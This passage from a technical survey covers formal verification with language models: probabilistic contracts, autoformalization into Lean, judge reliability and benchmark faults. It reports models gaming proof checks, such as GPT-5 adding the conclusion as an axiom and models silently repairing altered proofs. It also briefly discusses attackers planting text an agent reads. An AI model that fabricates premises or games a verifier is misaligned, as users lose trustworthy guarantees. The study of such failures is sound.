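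ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence. A Lean proof assigns probability 1 to a contract. Simulated tests give a lower limit on that probability and a confidence level, which is the share of repeated analyses whose limit would be correct. For an assumption, the user enters a probability and a confidence level, and the theory treats these numbers as if a sound procedure had produced them. Vin and colleagues assume that the pieces of evidence are independent, so they can multiply the confidence levels.

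Their first test case is an automatic braking system with a radar, a laser and a camera. They assumed that the radar and the laser are accurate under the conditions their makers guarantee, and proved in Lean that taking the median of the three readings preserves this accuracy. The proof covered 35% of the driving situations, and they spent all the simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, the tool certified that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% without the makers' guarantees. In the drone case, the figures were 99.81% and 99.61%.

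Some of that gain depends on trusting the laser's guarantee. If the guarantee is false, the simulations won't reveal it, because they skip the situations it covers. However, the tool prints a tree of all the evidence, including the assumptions, so a reader can see which parts rely on trust.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the Lean proofs for the drone in a few minutes. This added no risk, since ScenicProver generates the theorem statements and Lean checks the proofs. If the agent had instead supplied the sensors' reliability, nothing in the tool would have checked that number.

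### Contracts for language-model agents

Several proposals from 2026 apply contracts to agents, which are language models that act through software tools or robots. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use the example of a robot that visits care-home residents and brings them water. One layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and policies. A second checks that the building is in a state for which the robot is certified, and a third limits its movements. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the robot is safe with probability at least

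p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

This is the sum bound again. At 99% per layer it gives 97%.

Bensalem and colleagues offer a second formula, meant to be tighter, that adds back the probability that two layers fail together, for each of the three pairs of layers. But the result is an upper limit on the probability that the robot is safe, not a lower one. Suppose that all three layers fail together 10% of the time and never fail otherwise. The first formula gives 0.7 and the second gives 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, although the robot is safe only 90% of the time. The mistake matters most when several layers rely on the same language model, because they are then likely to fail together.

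The exact probability is the chance that the first layer works, times the chance that the second works given that the first did, times the chance that the third works given that the first two did. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to estimate these numbers for agents. Each step of an agent's run depends on the previous ones, which violates the assumptions of standard statistics, and changing the model makes all the old estimates obsolete.

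Compared with independent failures, shared failures make a system less likely to fail when every layer must work, but more likely to fail when one layer is meant to catch another's mistakes. Two checkers that each miss 1% of false premises will together let through only 0.01% if their errors are independent, but up to 1% if they have the same blind spots.

Under an ordinary contract, a component guarantees nothing if its assumption fails even slightly. Bensalem and colleagues would like the guarantee to weaken in proportion to how far the assumption is from true. This makes sense for speeds and distances, but they note that no suitable measure of distance exists for the meaning of text. A guarantee that weakens gradually would also help little with the payment handler, where a single forged request that gets through is enough to cause harm.

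Xiao and colleagues check contracts while the agent runs, without using probabilities. In one of their examples, the assumption is that a policy service provides valid authorization data, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. A program with no language model in it checks each contract against the record of the agent's tool calls. It reports a failed assumption separately from a broken guarantee and can block an action for either reason. The program can check only some assumptions, however. It can confirm that the service returned a limit of 500 euros but not that 500 is the right limit.

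### One false premise that proves everything

These calculations start from a figure such as 1%, which in practice is an average over many statements. But a proof uses particular statements, and a single bad one can make anything provable. A later section reports how often models fabricate axioms.

The earlier loop runs while x < n. A verifier that checks whether x < n holds every time the program reaches the start of the loop will reject that guess. If the model instead supplies the guess as a premise, the verifier assumes it without checking. No run can satisfy that premise and also leave the loop, so the verifier will accept any claim about the end of the program, including y = 2x, y = 17 and 0 = 1.

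At the end of the program, the premises include "x < n" and, because the loop has stopped, "x is not below n".

1. Since x < n, it is true that "x < n or y = 17".
2. Since x is not below n, the first half is out, which leaves y = 17.

Any other statement could take the place of y = 17, so a contradiction proves everything.

The premise is also true almost every time. If n is 100, the program reaches the start of the loop 101 times, and x < n holds every time except the last. Spot checks on random passes would therefore find it true about 99% of the time. The sum bound is still valid, but it needs the probability that the premise holds on every pass. That probability is zero, so the bound on the chance of a false conclusion is 100%.

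### Why a proof's premises are not average ones

An error rate that is accurate for whole statements can still be wrong for the statements that end up in a proof. One reason is that a proof search system that tries many premises keeps the ones that close the goal, and false premises can be especially likely to do so.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model offers 10,000 statements, of which 1% are false. A true statement is enough to finish the proof 2% of the time. A false one is enough 50% of the time, often because it contradicts something else. Then 50 of the 100 false statements close the goal, as do 198 of the 9,900 true ones. Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line:

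Pr(false | closes the goal) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.20

So the error rate among the statements that finish a proof is about 20%, even though the model's overall rate is 1%.

True premises never prove a false conclusion, so when a program has a bug and everything else in the proof is correct, any added statement that completes the proof must be false. Lahiri's unrestricted agents completed some of their false proofs by adding such statements.

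The sum bound accounts for selection only if the sum covers every statement the search could have used. With 500 candidates that each have a 1% chance of being false, the sum is 500%, which is useless as a bound. If the errors are independent, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one false statement is available to the search.

Error rates also change when the inputs do. Suppose a model gets 0.5% of statements wrong when it draws them from common documents and 5.5% wrong when it draws them from rare ones. On a test set with nine common documents for every rare one, the average error rate is 1%. A company that uses the model only on rare documents gets 5.5%. For 20 premises, the sum bound is then 110%, and with independent errors the chance of at least one false premise is about 68%. ScenicProver's results are similarly limited, since they hold only for the mix of situations that the user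 describes, in simulation. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

A low average error rate does not protect against an attacker. If one text in 10,000 misleads a model, ordinary users will see an error rate of 0.01%, but an attacker who finds that text can send it every time. The payment handler is exposed to this attack if outsiders can edit the documentation that the model reads.

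In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026), the founders of the security company ZAST.AI, design a system for the case in which an attacker fully controls what the model proposes. In one of their examples, a payment to "merchant 9" has been approved and software must look up the merchant's bank account. A compromised lookup could insert the attacker's account and sign the result with a genuine signature. The system therefore also requires a signed entry from a trusted directory that links the merchant to the account. More generally, each stage must guarantee what the next stage assumes.

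None of 2,560 simulated attacks caused a harmful action in the full system, while 65.6% succeeded against the best version with some of the checks missing. The attacks came from a fixed list of fault types, and Zheng and Yang do not present the results as an estimate of real-world risk. The system still depends on the directory being right, which they don't try to prove, but an attacker cannot supply that premise just by writing text the model will read.

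### A logic that tolerates contradictions

Another response is to use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not prove every statement. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) use one where a language model's output determines which basic statements count as true.

For each basic statement the system sends the model two separate prompts, one to verify it and one to refute it. The answers are independent of each other, so there are four possible results. The statement "America was discovered in 1492", for example, came back as neither verified nor refuted, because the answer depends on whose discovery counts. (The logic also has a value for prompts that get no usable answer, which never occurred in the tests.)

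Allen and colleagues tried this on 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two sets, GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). The larger models they used gave these results:

| Model's answers | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Verified only | 21% | 23% |
| Refuted only | 38% | 36% |
| Both verified and refuted | 30% | 31% |
| Neither | 11% | 11% |

The models contradicted themselves on almost a third of the pairs. In ordinary logic, one such contradiction among the premises would make every statement provable.

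To see how the paraconsistent logic prevents this, suppose that the model both verifies and refutes "x < n". Negating a statement swaps its two answers, so "x is not below n" also counts as verified. "x < n or y = 17" counts as verified too, because its first half does. But "y = 17" counts as verified only if the model has verified it, so the second step of the earlier derivation no longer works. However, the same step also fails in harmless cases. From "this order ships free or costs 5 euros to ship" and "it does not ship free", the logic does not allow the conclusion that shipping costs 5 euros.

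The soundness theorem is that any conclusion provable from verified premises also counts as verified, where "verified" refers to the model's answers. The proof is short because the system stores the model's first answer for each statement and never asks again. The stored answers are in effect a fixed table of truth values, and an earlier theorem already covers every such table.

The argument therefore holds even if the answers in the table are random. The theorem of Allen and colleagues is about what follows from the table. Lemur's theorem also holds for random guesses, but its conclusion is about what the program does, because a verifier has checked each guess against the program.

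The table's accuracy has to be measured, and Allen and colleagues did this with macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances false positives against misses. The larger models gave a clear verdict on about 58% of the pairs, and on those they scored 0.70 on GPQA and 0.74 on SimpleQA. When they had to give a single verdict on every pair, they scored 0.63 and 0.66. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, all far behind current ones, so the scores are out of date. Allen and colleagues tested only this judging step and have not built the complete reasoning system.

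A better model would fill in the table more accurately, but the logic would still treat a false statement as true if the model verified it and failed to refute it. For example, the model might do this with the rule that every order above 100 euros ships free, in a shop that always charges for shipping. The rule contradicts none of the other premises, so it leads to the same false conclusion about the customer's bill as it would in ordinary logic.

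## Experiments on translation from natural language to formal statements

No proof checker can tell whether a formal statement means the same thing as its English source, so researchers have to measure how often models translate correctly. Most of this work concerns mathematics and Lean. A statement "compiles" if Lean can parse it and find a suitable type for every expression. It can compile without a proof, because Lean accepts the placeholder `sorry` in place of one and only gives a warning.

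### Three wrong translations of one sentence

Consider the sentence "If x is a positive real number, then x + 1/x is at least 2". A faithful translation is:

```
theorem faithful (x : ℝ) (h : 0 < x) : x + 1 / x ≥ 2 := by sorry
```

The brackets declare a real number x and a hypothesis, named h, that x is positive. The claim comes after them. These three versions also compile, but none of them is faithful:

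```
theorem dropped (x : ℝ) : x + 1 / x ≥ 2 := by sorry

theorem domain (x : ℕ) (h : 0 < x) : x + 1 / x ≥ 2 := by sorry

theorem smuggled (x : ℝ) (h : 0 < x) (g : x + 1 / x ≥ 2) :
    x + 1 / x ≥ 2 := by sorry
```

`dropped` leaves out the hypothesis that x is positive. It is false, since x = −1 gives −2.

`domain` changes x from a real number to a whole number. Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so 1/2 becomes 0. The theorem is true because the left side is 2 when x is 1 or 2 and equals x for larger x. But it doesn't cover x = 0.5, and its proof has little to do with the original problem.

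`smuggled` assumes the goal under the name g, so its whole proof is the letter g.

The harm a mistranslation does depends on whether the pipeline uses the statement as a goal or a premise. As goals, `domain` and `smuggled` are dangerous because the kernel will accept proofs of them. Dropping a hypothesis only makes a goal harder to prove. `dropped` has no proof, and if it did, the original claim would follow. As premises, `domain` and `smuggled` are harmless because they are true, but `dropped` gives −2 ≥ 2 when x is −1, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The same reasoning applies when a model translates a company's written policies, which a later section covers.

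Real mistranslations are harder to spot. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) gives the example of a textbook exercise to show that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version requires that whenever the set contains a matrix A, it also contains A⁻¹. On paper, this implies that A has an inverse. But Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, defines A⁻¹ for every matrix and sets it to zero when no inverse exists. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every hypothesis but lacks the identity matrix, so the Lean statement is false. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

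In another example, a condition requires a function to map every loop in a region to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The Lean version requires only that some shrinkable loop exists. A loop that stays at a single point meets this requirement, so the Lean condition always holds.

*The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (Dai, Yan and Lin, 2026) adds to the list reversed inequalities and concepts that a model has swapped for closely related ones, such as a convergent series for a convergent sequence. In competition problems, *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports missing brackets, wrong library functions, omitted parts of the question and variables restricted to non-negative numbers.

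### Compiling and faithful translations of textbook statements

Zhang and colleagues tested translation into Lean on 227 statements from four open textbooks on algebra, topology, real analysis and complex analysis. The books contain no Lean, and a statement may have several faithful translations, so they compared each translation with the English. A translation passed if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

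The main system is an agent built on GPT-5.2. It can request a draft from a specialized translation model, look up names in Mathlib, search the web and compile its attempts. Of its 227 translations, 198 compiled (87.2%) and the judges accepted 131 (57.7%).

To check the judges, three human reviewers scored all 67 translations that compiled but failed the test, without seeing the judges' grades. By majority vote, they found 54 wrong and 13 faithful. A fourth reviewer looked at a random sample of 70 accepted translations and found 67 of them faithful. At these rates, about 61% of all the translations were faithful, slightly more than the judges accepted, and about 30% of those that compiled were wrong.

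Zhang and colleagues repeated the check on a different system, Harmonic's Aristotle, using 60 random statements from the same set. Aristotle returned 59 translations, and the automatic test agreed with the majority of reviewers on 54 of them. Pairs of reviewers agreed with each other on 76% to 91% of the translations, so some of the remaining error reflects disagreement about what counts as faithful. In one case, the original problem was to prove that a map is an injective homomorphism. The Lean statement covers only injectivity, because the map's type already makes it a homomorphism. Two reviewers rejected this translation and one accepted it.

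Every other system in the comparison also produced translations that compiled but failed the test. For seven systems that worked without tools, these made up between 1.3% and 21.2% of the statements. A low share can result from few translations compiling, so it isn't a sign of quality. For GPT-5.2 without tools, the gap between the compile rate and the pass rate was only 4 percentage points because only 24% of its translations compiled.

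### What compiler feedback repairs

Many translation systems send Lean's error messages back to the model and let it try again. To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues ran their agent with every combination of its three kinds of tools. Without tools, 54 translations compiled and the judges accepted 45. With compiler feedback alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. Feedback therefore added 149 translations that compiled, but 67 of those, or 45%, had the wrong meaning.

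The design of the agent helps to explain this. Its instructions are to translate faithfully, but a run ends the first time the code compiles. Error messages show only what Lean rejects, and the model can fix an error by either correcting a hypothesis or deleting it. Among versions with feedback, the judges accepted 83% of translations from runs of one or two steps but only 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements take more steps, so the extra steps may not be the cause of the lower rate. Letting the agent look up library names as well as compile its code reduced the failures of meaning from 76 to 57.

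Dai and colleagues separate the two kinds of error with a table they call the signal-coverage matrix. It sorts translations by whether they compile and whether they have the right meaning. (For code that doesn't compile, the judge decides whether the meaning would be right if someone fixed the errors.) They tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on ProofNet#, a set of 186 undergraduate problems that come with reference translations. Claude Opus 4.7 compared each output with its reference:

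| | One attempt | With up to three retries |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles, right meaning | 95 | 131 |
| Compiles, wrong meaning | 16 | 10 |
| Doesn't compile, right meaning | 61 | 41 |
| Doesn't compile, wrong meaning | 14 | 4 |

Most of the improvement came from the 61 translations that had the right meaning but didn't compile. Retries fixed 23 of them. Two other methods, one that keeps the first of four samples to compile and one that has the model fill in a structured form, also fixed 23. Many of the unfixed translations used plausible names for things that don't exist in Mathlib.

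The number of compiling translations with the wrong meaning fell only from 16 to 10, but 14 of the original 16 were correct in the second run and 8 new wrong translations appeared. The original 16 had compiled without errors, so error messages about them can't explain this change. The second run started from new drafts, so some of the turnover may be chance variation in the drafts or in the judge's verdicts.

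In this experiment, only 5 of the 30 translations that newly compiled (17%) had the wrong meaning, compared with 45% in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. DeepSeek V4-Pro's translations compiled 60% of the time before any feedback, and it had at most three retries, while GPT-5.2 started from 24% and had up to 24 steps. The judges also compared different things. We therefore can't predict from either study how many errors feedback will add to another system.

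### When the translator is better than the judge

In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues gave the same 227 statements to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. With one attempt and no tools, 94.3% and 96.0% of their translations compiled. GPT-5.2 was the only judge this time, and it accepted 83.3% of each model's 227 translations. It had earlier accepted 20.7% of its own one-shot translations.

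That left 54 translations that compiled but GPT-5.2 rejected. Opus 5.5 reviewed these with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked the reviews. They classified only 4 of the 54 as translation errors and attributed the rest to mistakes by GPT-5.2 as judge, to faulty textbook statements, or to both. On rejections that people had already labelled, the same procedure missed 10 of 57 real errors. Opus 5.5 was also partly reviewing its own work. But some of the evidence that GPT-5.2 misjudged translations doesn't depend on either reviewer. In nine cases, it accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, although Lean proved the two equivalent. In one of these cases, the two translations had identical text, but GPT-5.2 graded one 10 and the other 2.

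A simple formula explains why a judge's rejections become less informative as translators improve. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, f the share of faithful translations that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Then the share of rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Suppose a check rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of translations are wrong, 79% of the rejections are real errors, but if only 1% are wrong, 8% are.

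A user who relies on accepted translations needs a different number, the share of those that are wrong:

em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − f))

With f and m at 10%, this is 4.5% when 30% of translations are wrong and about 0.1% when 1% are. The lower figure assumes that m stays at 10%, but a better translator may make subtler mistakes, which the judge is more likely to miss. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations of the two newer models, so both m and the true error rate are unknown for them.

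A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Across all the systems, Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. In one case, the Lean version of a statement about series used the hypothesis `HasSum`, which for real numbers implies that the series converges absolutely. The source did not assume absolute convergence, so the translation wrongly excluded series such as 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …. Both judges and two of the three human reviewers accepted the translation, and only a later check in Lean exposed the error.

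Programs that compare formal statements don't make the same mistakes as a language model, but they make others. Dai and colleagues also scored their outputs with GTED, which measures how much the structure of a translation differs from that of its reference. After retries, Claude Opus 4.7 judged 70.4% of the translations faithful, compared with 44.1% under GTED, so two papers could report results 26 points apart for the same outputs. GTED penalizes rewrites that don't change the meaning. For example, it gave a similarity of 0.143 to two statements that differed only in that one wrote a function type with an arrow and the other with "for all".

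### Errors in the benchmarks

Reference translations are useful only if they are correct. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants. The checks flagged 4,833 possible problems, 398 of which a program could certify as faults, for example by finding a counterexample, a theorem with contradictory hypotheses or an unsound axiom. Such faults can raise or lower a prover's score, since a vacuous theorem is trivial to prove and a false one can't be proved.

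*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, by Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, introduced ProofNet#, a corrected version of an older benchmark, along with a new measure of equivalence. ProofNet# still contains errors. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, only two problems had translations that compiled with the "wrong" meaning both before and after retries, and in both cases the mistake was in the reference. One exercise is to prove that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is never an integer, but the reference adds up n copies of 1/(n + 2), which comes to n/(n + 2). In the other, the reference expresses "p is a zero divisor" as "p divides 0", which is true of every p.

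The English statement can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their 227 statements. Nine of these were false in the original textbooks, and the others lacked context or used an undefined term. On three of the false ones, Opus 5.5 added the missing condition, while GPT-6 Astra translated the sentence as it stood. GPT-5.2 rejected the repairs and gave the literal versions a score of 10, but it did the opposite on another false statement. A mathematician building a library wants the repaired theorem, but someone using Lean to check a textbook needs a translation that preserves the error.

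Benchmark errors distort results most clearly in miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems in English and Lean. By 2025 researchers had reported accuracies of 97% for translating its problems and 69% for proving its Lean statements. If the two steps were independent, a system that did both would solve about 67% of the problems. Ospanov and colleagues built such systems and had people compare each proved theorem with the original problem. Their main result was an accuracy of about 36%. The strongest prover they tried reached 49.2% on the test half of the set, still far below 67%.

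They trace the drop to several causes. One is that the 97% figure came from a language-model judge. On the test half, that judge gave the same translation system 97.5%, and human reviewers gave it 62.7%. For a second translator, Kimina, the judge's score was 98.4% and the human reviewers' score was 90.6%.

The 69% is the prover's score on the benchmark's own Lean statements, many of which are easier than the English problems. Some omit part of the question or add a helpful assumption, and some include the answer that contestants were supposed to find. A faithful translator would give the prover the harder, original problems, to which the 69% doesn't apply. The two accuracies are therefore for different sets of problems, so multiplying them makes no sense.

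Errors in the English problem statements cause further losses, because a system can translate a faulty statement accurately and still prove something other than the competition problem. With Kimina's translator and prover, Lean accepted proofs for 60.2% of the test problems, but the score fell to 35.2% when Ospanov and colleagues gave no credit for heavily simplified theorems. They then corrected the English and more than 300 of the Lean statements, including 16 that were impossible to prove. On the corrected set, Lean accepted proofs for 62.3% of the problems, and the stricter score was 58.6%, so most of the original 25-point gap came from errors in the benchmark. These models are now old, but multiplying scores from mismatched data is still misleading.

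### Rewording the source

Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change how a model translates it. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) used paraphrases written by language models and found that performance varied with the wording. Such paraphrases change many things at once. Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, instead wrote 60 fixed rules that each make one kind of change, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever", and never alter formulas.

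The study tested four OpenAI models and three small open models on undergraduate and competition problems, and reported that the two versions of a problem produced equivalent Lean statements in 19% to 56% of cases. Those percentages can't be right under the study's own definition, which counts a pair as equivalent only if both statements compile. For the OpenAI models, both compiled in at most 21% of pairs.

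Whatever the exact percentages, most of the differences arose because at least one statement failed to compile, which Lean catches. Often the model had used a name that doesn't exist in Mathlib (such as `SimpleGroup` instead of `IsSimpleGroup`) or made a syntax error. When both statements compiled, they nearly always had the same meaning. But too few compiled to show how often a rewording changes the meaning for a model that usually writes valid Lean.

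*Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the translation of whole proofs. Seven models translated 744 problems with their proofs, each in the original wording and in four paraphrases. An output counted as correct if it compiled and a judge found both the statement and the proof faithful. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 17.2% and 22.5% on the competition problems, depending on the wording. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score rose from 1.2% to 12.7% with one kind of paraphrase. The score combines compilation and faithfulness, so it doesn't show which of them changed.

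Gui and colleagues' other experiment isolates meaning. They changed one number or symbol in the source, often making it wrong, or deleted the reasons given for one step. They then looked for the change in the Lean output, even if the output didn't compile. For example, if a proof says "from 2x + 3 = 17 we get 2x = 14", they might change 14 to 16. A faithful translation contains 2x = 16, and Lean rejects the step. When the change was to a number or symbol in the proof, five of the seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept it in an average of 6.3% of the cases where the judge could identify the relevant line. In the rest, they restored the original. Two systems designed for translating proofs kept the change more often, in 41.8% and 26.1% of cases. When the reasons for a step were missing, the seven models supplied their own in 57% to 86% of identifiable cases on the competition problems.

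Lean can't catch this failure of meaning, since the restored proof is often valid. It matters most when someone uses the translation to check a person's proof, because the translator removes the mistake that the check was supposed to find. Models followed changes to the theorem's statement more often, but Gemini still restored the original in 73% to 86% of identifiable cases. The prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, which encourages repairs. Gui and colleagues suggest that asking models to preserve errors might help.

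### Research projects and rates in use

Unlike textbook exercises and competition problems, which are short and self-contained, a new statement in a research project has to fit thousands of lines of existing definitions. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization*, tested open models on 27 such projects. They gave each model the part of a Lean file that precedes a theorem, along with the matching passage from the paper being formalized, and asked for the theorem's statement. Goedel-Prover's statements compiled most often, for 78% of the 250 theorems, but only 30% both compiled and, according to a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the passage.

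A faithful formalization often has to differ from its source, so even a match with the passage isn't enough. Khaitan and colleagues collected 1,160 places where Lean projects depart from the papers they formalize and sorted the changes into 17 types. In their data, 97 labels mark a changed hypothesis and 53 mark a correction to the paper. Only 11 mark a mistranslation, but this isn't an error rate, because an audit had already removed projects with misformalized results.

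They therefore also compared each statement with the project's own formal version. Of 90 statements by an open Qwen model that matched the paper, 31 differed from the project's version, in some cases because they lacked a hypothesis that the paper took for granted. Training the model on examples from other projects raised its agreement with the projects' versions from 30% to 39% but did not change its agreement with the papers. Two judge models nearly always agreed on whether a statement matched the project's version but often disagreed on whether it matched the paper. A new theorem has no reference version, so only the less reliable comparison with the paper is possible. A later section describes tools that try to detect unfaithful translations without a reference.

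None of these percentages is an error rate for translation in everyday use. Khaitan and colleagues tested no frontier models and drew their tasks only from places where the Lean code departs from the paper it formalizes, which are probably harder than average. Zhang and colleagues used public textbooks, so newer models may have seen the statements in training, which would inflate those models' results. Users' own statements may also be less precise than those in either study, and users differ in how carefully they read the output.

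*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* is closer to real use because it examines finished work. A coding agent formalized a textbook on differential equations, a subject that Mathlib barely covers. Language-model judges then examined its output and released formalizations from two other systems. They found recurring unfaithful formalizations in code that Lean's kernel had accepted.

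## Experiments on axioms and specifications written by models

The translations in the previous section were mostly goals, which a prover still has to prove. When a model translates premises, they become axioms, so a model that can't finish a proof can add the axiom it needs. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models do this. They define formalization gaming as an error in the formal version that lets a proof compile when a faithful version would not, whether or not the model meant to cheat.

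### Logic problems in one pass

Each problem consists of some premises in English and a conclusion. The model has to decide whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain given the premises, and to back up a definite answer with a Lean proof. Here is a small example in the same style, for the premises "Rex is a dog" and "every dog barks":

```
axiom Animal : Type
axiom Rex : Animal
axiom Dog : Animal → Prop
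axiom Barks : Animal → Prop
axiom premise1 : Dog Rex
axiom premise2 : ∀ a : Animal, Dog a → Barks a

theorem goal : Barks Rex := premise2 Rex premise1
```

The first four lines introduce the vocabulary and the next two state the premises. The proof applies the second premise to Rex. If the model had also written `axiom extra : Barks Rex`, Lean would have accepted the single word `extra` as the proof. The model invents every term in these problems, so there is no reference version like Mathlib's definitions, which limit how a model can translate a statement about matrices.

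Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 problems, 203 from the FOLIO dataset and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, and ran every condition three times. Both models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones. In the one-pass version, the model writes the axioms, theorem and proof together, and gets up to three attempts with Lean's error messages.

They also tried to provoke gaming. In the "directed" condition, they told the model to prove the conclusion true in one run and false in another, though it could report failure instead. The "nudged" condition added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough and removed the worked example of admitting failure. If the premises are consistent, a faithful translation can support at most one of the two proofs, so success in both runs suggests that the premises are inconsistent or that a translation is unfaithful.

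The models mostly did not force a proof. When they could choose any answer, they answered "uncertain" in 27% to 43% of cases, and 94% to 98% of their definite answers were correct. On FOLIO, proofs in both directions succeeded for 7 to 11 problems, depending on the model and condition. Most of these came from eight faulty problems, seven of which had contradictory premises. In one story, James both works and does not work in the lab, so any conclusion can be proved. Without the faulty problems, the count fell to between 0 and 4. On Multi-LogiEval, the count was 3 to 11, partly because some questions were ambiguous.

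A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, found an unfaithful formalization behind 29 of 124 wrong answers. The nudge seems to have had some effect, since 17 of the 49 wrong answers in that condition had unfaithful formalizations, compared with 12 of 75 in the other two conditions. The most common fault, in 11 cases, was adding common knowledge that the premises did not contain. Only two of the 29 formalizations included the conclusion itself as an axiom.

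The other 95 wrong answers are puzzling, because a valid proof from faithful axioms should give the right answer. Some must come from wrong labels or contradictory or ambiguous premises, but the judge probably also missed some errors. When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of its verdicts by hand, they found 6 errors it had missed. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the judge did not flag the change. The finding that one-pass gaming is rare therefore applies only to the kinds of gaming that these methods can detect.

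### Fixing the axioms before the proof

One safeguard is to settle the axioms before the model starts the proof. In a second set of runs, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof. It then received this code along with the original English, and had to replace `sorry` with a proof without changing anything else.

GPT-5 added axioms anyway, in 107 of 909 runs (12%). Two of these were on faulty problems, and the judge sorted the other 105:

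| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| An invention with no basis in either | 13 |
| Something that contradicts another axiom | 12 |
| Another error | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

Two-stage runs also produced more wrong answers. FOLIO has 69 problems whose correct answer is "uncertain", which makes 207 runs. GPT-5 gave a definite answer with a compiled proof in 13 of those runs when using one pass and in 90 when using two stages. For DeepSeek-R1, the number rose from 12 to 55.

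The design of the experiment encouraged this. In the first stage the model has to write a theorem before anyone knows whether it is provable, and in the second the prompt asks for "a valid proof". If the conclusion is false or uncertain, no such proof exists, and the model cannot go back to the first stage. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may have caused some of the fabrication. Their data fit that explanation: on the 73 problems where GPT-5 fabricated an axiom in only some runs, those runs averaged 2.06 attempts, compared with 1.31 for the rest. The model seems to have added axioms after attempts without them had failed, which is the selection effect described in the section on unchecked premises.

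The fabrication was easy to detect. A program compared the axioms before and after the second stage, which requires no judgment about what they mean. A stricter pipeline could prevent the model from adding axioms during the second stage by keeping them in a file that the model can't edit and accepting only a proof from the model. The axioms from the first stage could still be wrong.

### Two models, one missing step

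DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms between stages only twice. Its errors were mostly in the first stage, where this comparison can't detect them. Case 177, a FOLIO problem, shows the difference between the two models. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The conclusion, which the answer key marks as true, is that the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games.

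A careful proof needs a rule connecting the two: if an event takes place in a city, and a country wins the most medals in that city, then that country wins the most medals at the event. No premise states this rule, because human readers take it for granted.

GPT-5 used separate predicates for the place and the event. Its axiom was `WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo` and its goal was `WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics`. The translation was faithful, but the goal did not follow from the axiom. In the second stage, GPT-5 could have added the missing rule, but it added the goal itself as an axiom. Lean accepted the proof, yet GPT-5 gave "uncertain" as its final answer. That answer was honest, since the proof assumed its conclusion, but it did not match the answer key.

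DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as `wonMostMedals US lastOlympic`, the same formula as its goal. It had written in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The proof succeeded, and the model's answer, "true", matched the answer key. Comparing the axioms between stages did not reveal the error because they had not changed, and the judge also missed it.

So DeepSeek-R1 got the problem right with an unfaithful translation, while the model that translated it faithfully got it wrong. DeepSeek-R1 would score higher on a test that counts only correct answers and accepted proofs. Its reading of the sentence was natural and did no harm here, but it took the only real step of the argument while translating, where Lean could not check it. If the games had been held elsewhere, the same shortcut would have produced an equally valid proof of a false conclusion.

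### Training on the verifier's verdict

Neither model in these experiments was rewarded for an accepted proof. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts, and training makes the ones with high scores more likely. Using a verifier to assign the scores is attractive because it is automatic and it is hard to get an invalid proof past it, but it also gives high scores to attempts that exploit weaknesses in the specification.

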